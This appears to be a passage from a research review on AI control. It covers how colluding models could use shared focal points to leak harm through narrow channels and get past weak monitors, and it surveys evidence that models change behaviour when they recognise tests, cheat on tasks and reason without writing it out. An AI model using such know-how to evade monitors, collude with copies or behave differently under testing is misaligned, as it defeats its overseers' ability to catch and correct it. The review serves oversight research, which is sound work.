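*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) makes the most developed case for concern. It starts from a problem the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1973. A customer gives private data to a service program, which sends a bill to its owner. The program could hide some of the data in the exact amount of the bill. Lampson suggested that customers who can't remove such a channel should reduce how much information it can carry.

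That advice works less well if the program and its owner can each reason about what matters to the other. Suppose the customer's record contains 1,000 yes-or-no facts, and the bill can carry only one bit, enough to reveal one of them. Revealing that the customer is likely to default on a loan would cost the customer $10,000, and revealing any other fact would cost $1. A program that leaked a fact at random would do about $11 of harm on average, while one that chose the worst fact would do $10,000.

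To use the bit, the owner has to know which fact it refers to. Naming one fact out of 1,000 would normally take about ten more bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the loan question stands out to both sides as the one that matters, the program doesn't need to send those bits, so the cap on the channel no longer limits the harm, even though the program stays within it.

Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which would restore the link between information and harm:

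- the sender isn't strategic;
- the two sides lack the shared knowledge to make a harmful fact stand out to both;
- the channel carries less information than the most damaging fact contains.

Ordinary limits often meet the third condition when the harm is spread over a long document, but the condition is much harder to meet when the harm lies in a single fact. If 1% of customers are likely to default, the answer for one customer contains only 0.08 bits on average, so a one-bit limit is about twelve times too loose.

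A colluding monitor might also need to know only whether a piece of bad work came from the other model or from developers testing the monitor, so the argument carries over to AI control. But it doesn't depend on the observer being weaker. The customer can see as well as anyone that the loan question matters most, and still not know which amounts on the bill mean yes. Schroeder de Witt shows that shared salience makes a small channel more dangerous, which could be true even when everyone finds the same things salient.

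### Does capability help the models more than the monitor?

The paper's second claim is more relevant to weak monitors. Schroeder de Witt argues that monitors may not keep up as both they and the models improve, because the models' gains go directly into coordinating. A monitor's gains, on this argument, mainly help it interpret messages, probe systems and narrow channels, and capable models could undermine all three. The paper doesn't measure this asymmetry.

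Engels and colleagues measured something similar with older models. In four games, one player tried to evade oversight and the other tried to prevent it. The researchers gave each model a separate rating for each role, like a chess player's Elo rating, and compared these with a rating of its general ability.

| Game | Overseer's task | What happened as general ability rose |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the culprit among the players | Both roles improved, the overseer faster |
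| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Only the overseer improved |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Only the overseer improved |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw planted in a program | Both improved, the evader faster |

In three of the four games, ability helped the overseer more. The exception is the game closest to the code monitoring used in AI control. Stronger models did better in that game because they more often produced a flaw that worked, but their working flaws were no more likely to get past the overseer. Ability therefore improved the fourth of the five conditions and left the fifth roughly unchanged.

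These results are less reassuring for a monitor that stays weak. Suppose that every 100 points of general ability add 50 points to a model's rating as an overseer and 25 to its rating as an evader, and that two players start level. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((evader's rating − overseer's rating) / 400)).

In this example, general ability helps the overseer more than the evader. If both gain 400 points of it, the overseer's chance rises from 50% to 64%, but if only the evader gains them, the overseer's chance falls to 36%. The second case applies to a trusted monitor that developers keep unchanged while the models it watches improve.

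Engels and colleagues also estimated the chance that oversight would succeed if developers bridged a gap in steps, with each trusted model overseeing a somewhat stronger one that then became the next overseer. Across a gap of 400 points, their estimates were 52% for Debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games.

The gap may be smaller in practice. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that developers now often build monitors from their own internal models, and proposes that outside evaluators check whether these monitors can be trusted. A stronger monitor might also miss the same things as the models it watches, if the similarity between models' mistakes that Goel and colleagues found extends to monitoring.

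None of the four games required two evaders to find each other without communicating, so they don't test private focal points. They do show that the balance between models and monitors varies with the task, which is evidence against a general rule favoring either side.

### Recognising the act

A monitor that recognises a harmful act need not know what prompted it. To see how much this helps, suppose a monitor can stop an act in two independent ways. It recognises the act itself with probability a, and it anticipates the models' focal point with probability s. It misses the act with probability

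(1 − a)(1 − s).

A monitor that can't find the focal point can use only the first way, so it misses with probability 1 − a. The table shows how much it loses compared with a monitor that anticipates the focal point 80% of the time.

| Chance of recognising the act | Missed when the monitor anticipates 80% of focal points | Missed when it anticipates none | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
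| 60% | 8% | 40% | 32 points |
| 10% | 18% | 90% | 72 points |

Real tasks probably cover this whole range. *Loss of Oversight* (2026), a report by Taylor and others at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), concludes that watching actions alone gives basic protection where harmful acts are obviously incriminating, but isn't sufficient. An agent that deletes a company's records is easier to catch than one that gives slightly worse research advice. Experts interviewed for UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether watching actions, with safeguards such as blocking or undoing suspicious ones, will be enough to prevent harm.

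Some acts leave nothing for any monitor to recognise. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested nine models on whether an assistant had revealed one customer's data to another. The monitor saw a single exchange, in which the assistant stated a personal detail such as an address. If the right customer's address and the wrong one's were equally plausible, every model scored about 50%, the same as guessing. The best possible score for judging a single record, when half the records are harmful, is

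½ + ½d,

where d measures how different the harmless and harmful records are, from 0 if they look exactly alike to 1 if they never do. The monitor's ability doesn't appear in the formula, so when d is 0 a stronger monitor can do no better than a weaker one.

When the difference was plain, for example when the assistant gave a blood type as a delivery address, a 20-line program caught every case, while the nine models averaged 61%. Xu then told seven of them to check whether the answer was of the right kind, and their average rose from 59% to 84%. More capable monitors did not clearly do better, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. On this task at least, monitors failed more because they didn't know what to check than because they lacked ability. That fits the earlier suggestion that a hint about where to look could help a weak monitor find a focal point.

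### Running the models again

A monitor that can't work out where two models will converge may be able to find out by sampling, with overseers giving the same task to several copies of a model and recording their choices. This supplies the knowledge of the models' habits that the earlier proof about informed observers requires, and the monitor doesn't need to understand the reasons for those habits. If a model chooses one option 80% of the time, a majority of five copies will choose it about 94% of the time.

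In Xu's experiment, monitors that had to imagine a second run of the assistant scored 50.4%, while those that received a real second run and a rule for comparing the two scored 90.0%. The imagined answers matched the real ones only 1.2% of the time, although guessing among the four possible values would have been right 25% of the time. The experiment concerned leaked data, but it suggests that a weak monitor should not rely on imagining what a stronger model would do.

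Overseers still have to decide what to compare. In another of Xu's tests, monitors that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. Monitors that treated any difference as suspicious caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but also flagged 75.7% of harmless answers. A tally of models' choices has the same weakness if it records only which file they changed and the time of the change was what mattered.

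Small tendencies also take many runs to detect. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the shift's size, so detecting a shift of one percentage point takes about 100 times as many runs as detecting a shift of ten points.

Sampling can fail altogether if the models behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose two models would choose a harmful option in real work, but recognise 90% of tests and choose a harmless option in those. An overseer who tests 20 copies would see the harmful choice about twice and might dismiss it as noise. If the copies all notice the same clues, the overseer might never see it.

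Recent evidence shows that models sometimes change their behaviour in tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task they could complete by cheating. Telling the models that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The test took a couple of days and covered one setting, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

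Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a different pattern at OpenAI. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its score, with correct and false descriptions moving the score in opposite directions. This is compatible with peralice's finding, because the line that peralice added also hinted at what the benchmark measured. For sampling, a model's guess about a test's purpose may therefore matter more than whether it notices that it is being tested.

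### Looking inside the models

Tools that read a model's internal activity may also work without identifying the focal point. A language model represents information as long lists of numbers, called activations. If a tool can detect from these that a model is treating a task as a chance to deceive its overseers, it doesn't have to predict which option the model will choose.

Such tools have already helped researchers study models that recognise tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but that the rate rose to about 8% when researchers suppressed the model's internal awareness of being tested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another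 to reconstruct the activations from that description. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test but didn't say so.

Anthropic now uses similar methods to judge how often this awareness affects what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and in 32% to 36% for three slightly older models. These percentages don't show whether the choices became better or worse, which is cheema's main complaint.

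Developers also monitor models' internal activity day to day. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, simple detectors trained on activations, as the first layer of its internal monitoring system. But Taylor and colleagues judge that the more advanced tools are not yet mature enough for broad safety-critical use. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) says improving, evaluating and deploying such tools has become more urgent because models may be doing more of their thinking without writing it out. The tools may also find little when models coordinate through habit, without considering each other.

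### Reasoning without writing it down

Overseers currently learn a lot from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. A monitor that can't anticipate a focal point might still detect from this reasoning that a model is looking for one. This gets harder as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it out.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in a project involving Redwood Research) estimates how much AI models can do without writing out their reasoning. The researchers gave 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, questions from 43 sets of tests and prevented them from writing any reasoning before they answered. They then worked out how long people typically need for questions that a model gets right half the time. For GPT-5.5, this was about three minutes.

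This length has doubled about every 373 days, though the uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. If the trend continues, it will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Even at the slowest rate in the interval, it would reach almost 10 minutes by 2030. The team measured human times for only some of the questions and used another model's estimates for others.

Ward and colleagues judge that three minutes may be enough for a model to recognise a test or choose among several visible options, but probably not enough to decide to collude with other copies. Finding a focal point is a choice among visible options, so a model might be able to do it silently today, while the decision to act against its developers would still probably appear in writing. At 25 minutes, both might be invisible.

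The estimate is a minimum, since a model could also hide reasoning inside ordinary text. It also doesn't cover the newest models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These results show that the lack of a written plan is becoming weaker evidence that a model has no plan, but neither shows that a model is hiding one.

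### Is coordination skill worth tracking?

*Schelling Coordination in LLMs*, a review, argues that skill at finding focal points is a poor measure of risk by itself. It recommends testing that skill together with strategic planning and situational awareness, in settings like those where developers would use the models.

GPT-4 matched nearly perfectly in games of heads or tails. But when another study asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to coordinate against a monitor in a coding task, the model succeeded in only 31 of 3,903 attempts (0.8%). These are different models on very different tasks, and the second task has no obvious chance rate to compare with. Still, someone who had seen only the first result would have badly overestimated the danger.

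The reason to track coordination anyway is that a low score can be more informative than a high one. In the table of five conditions, the more capable model's total risk was 2.5% when the chance of convergence was 70%. Raising that chance to 100% would increase the risk to 3.6%, while lowering it to 1% would cut the risk to 0.04%, however capable the model was in other ways.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* uses this kind of argument for two other abilities, understanding one's own situation and getting around oversight. A model that fails tests of both very likely couldn't carry out a harmful plan in secret, so the failure can support a case that the model is safe to use. Failing to coordinate would support a narrower claim, because a model that can't find a partner might still do harm alone. It would also be evidence only if developers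 had good reason to think the model was trying to coordinate.

Such a result may not hold for the next model. UK AISI warns that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some oversight could fail unnoticed. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers measure these properties, including models' ability to get past monitors, and forecast how they will change. They also suggest studying which monitoring methods are likely to fail together, since a model that recognises tests and reasons silently could weaken both sampling and reading its written reasoning.
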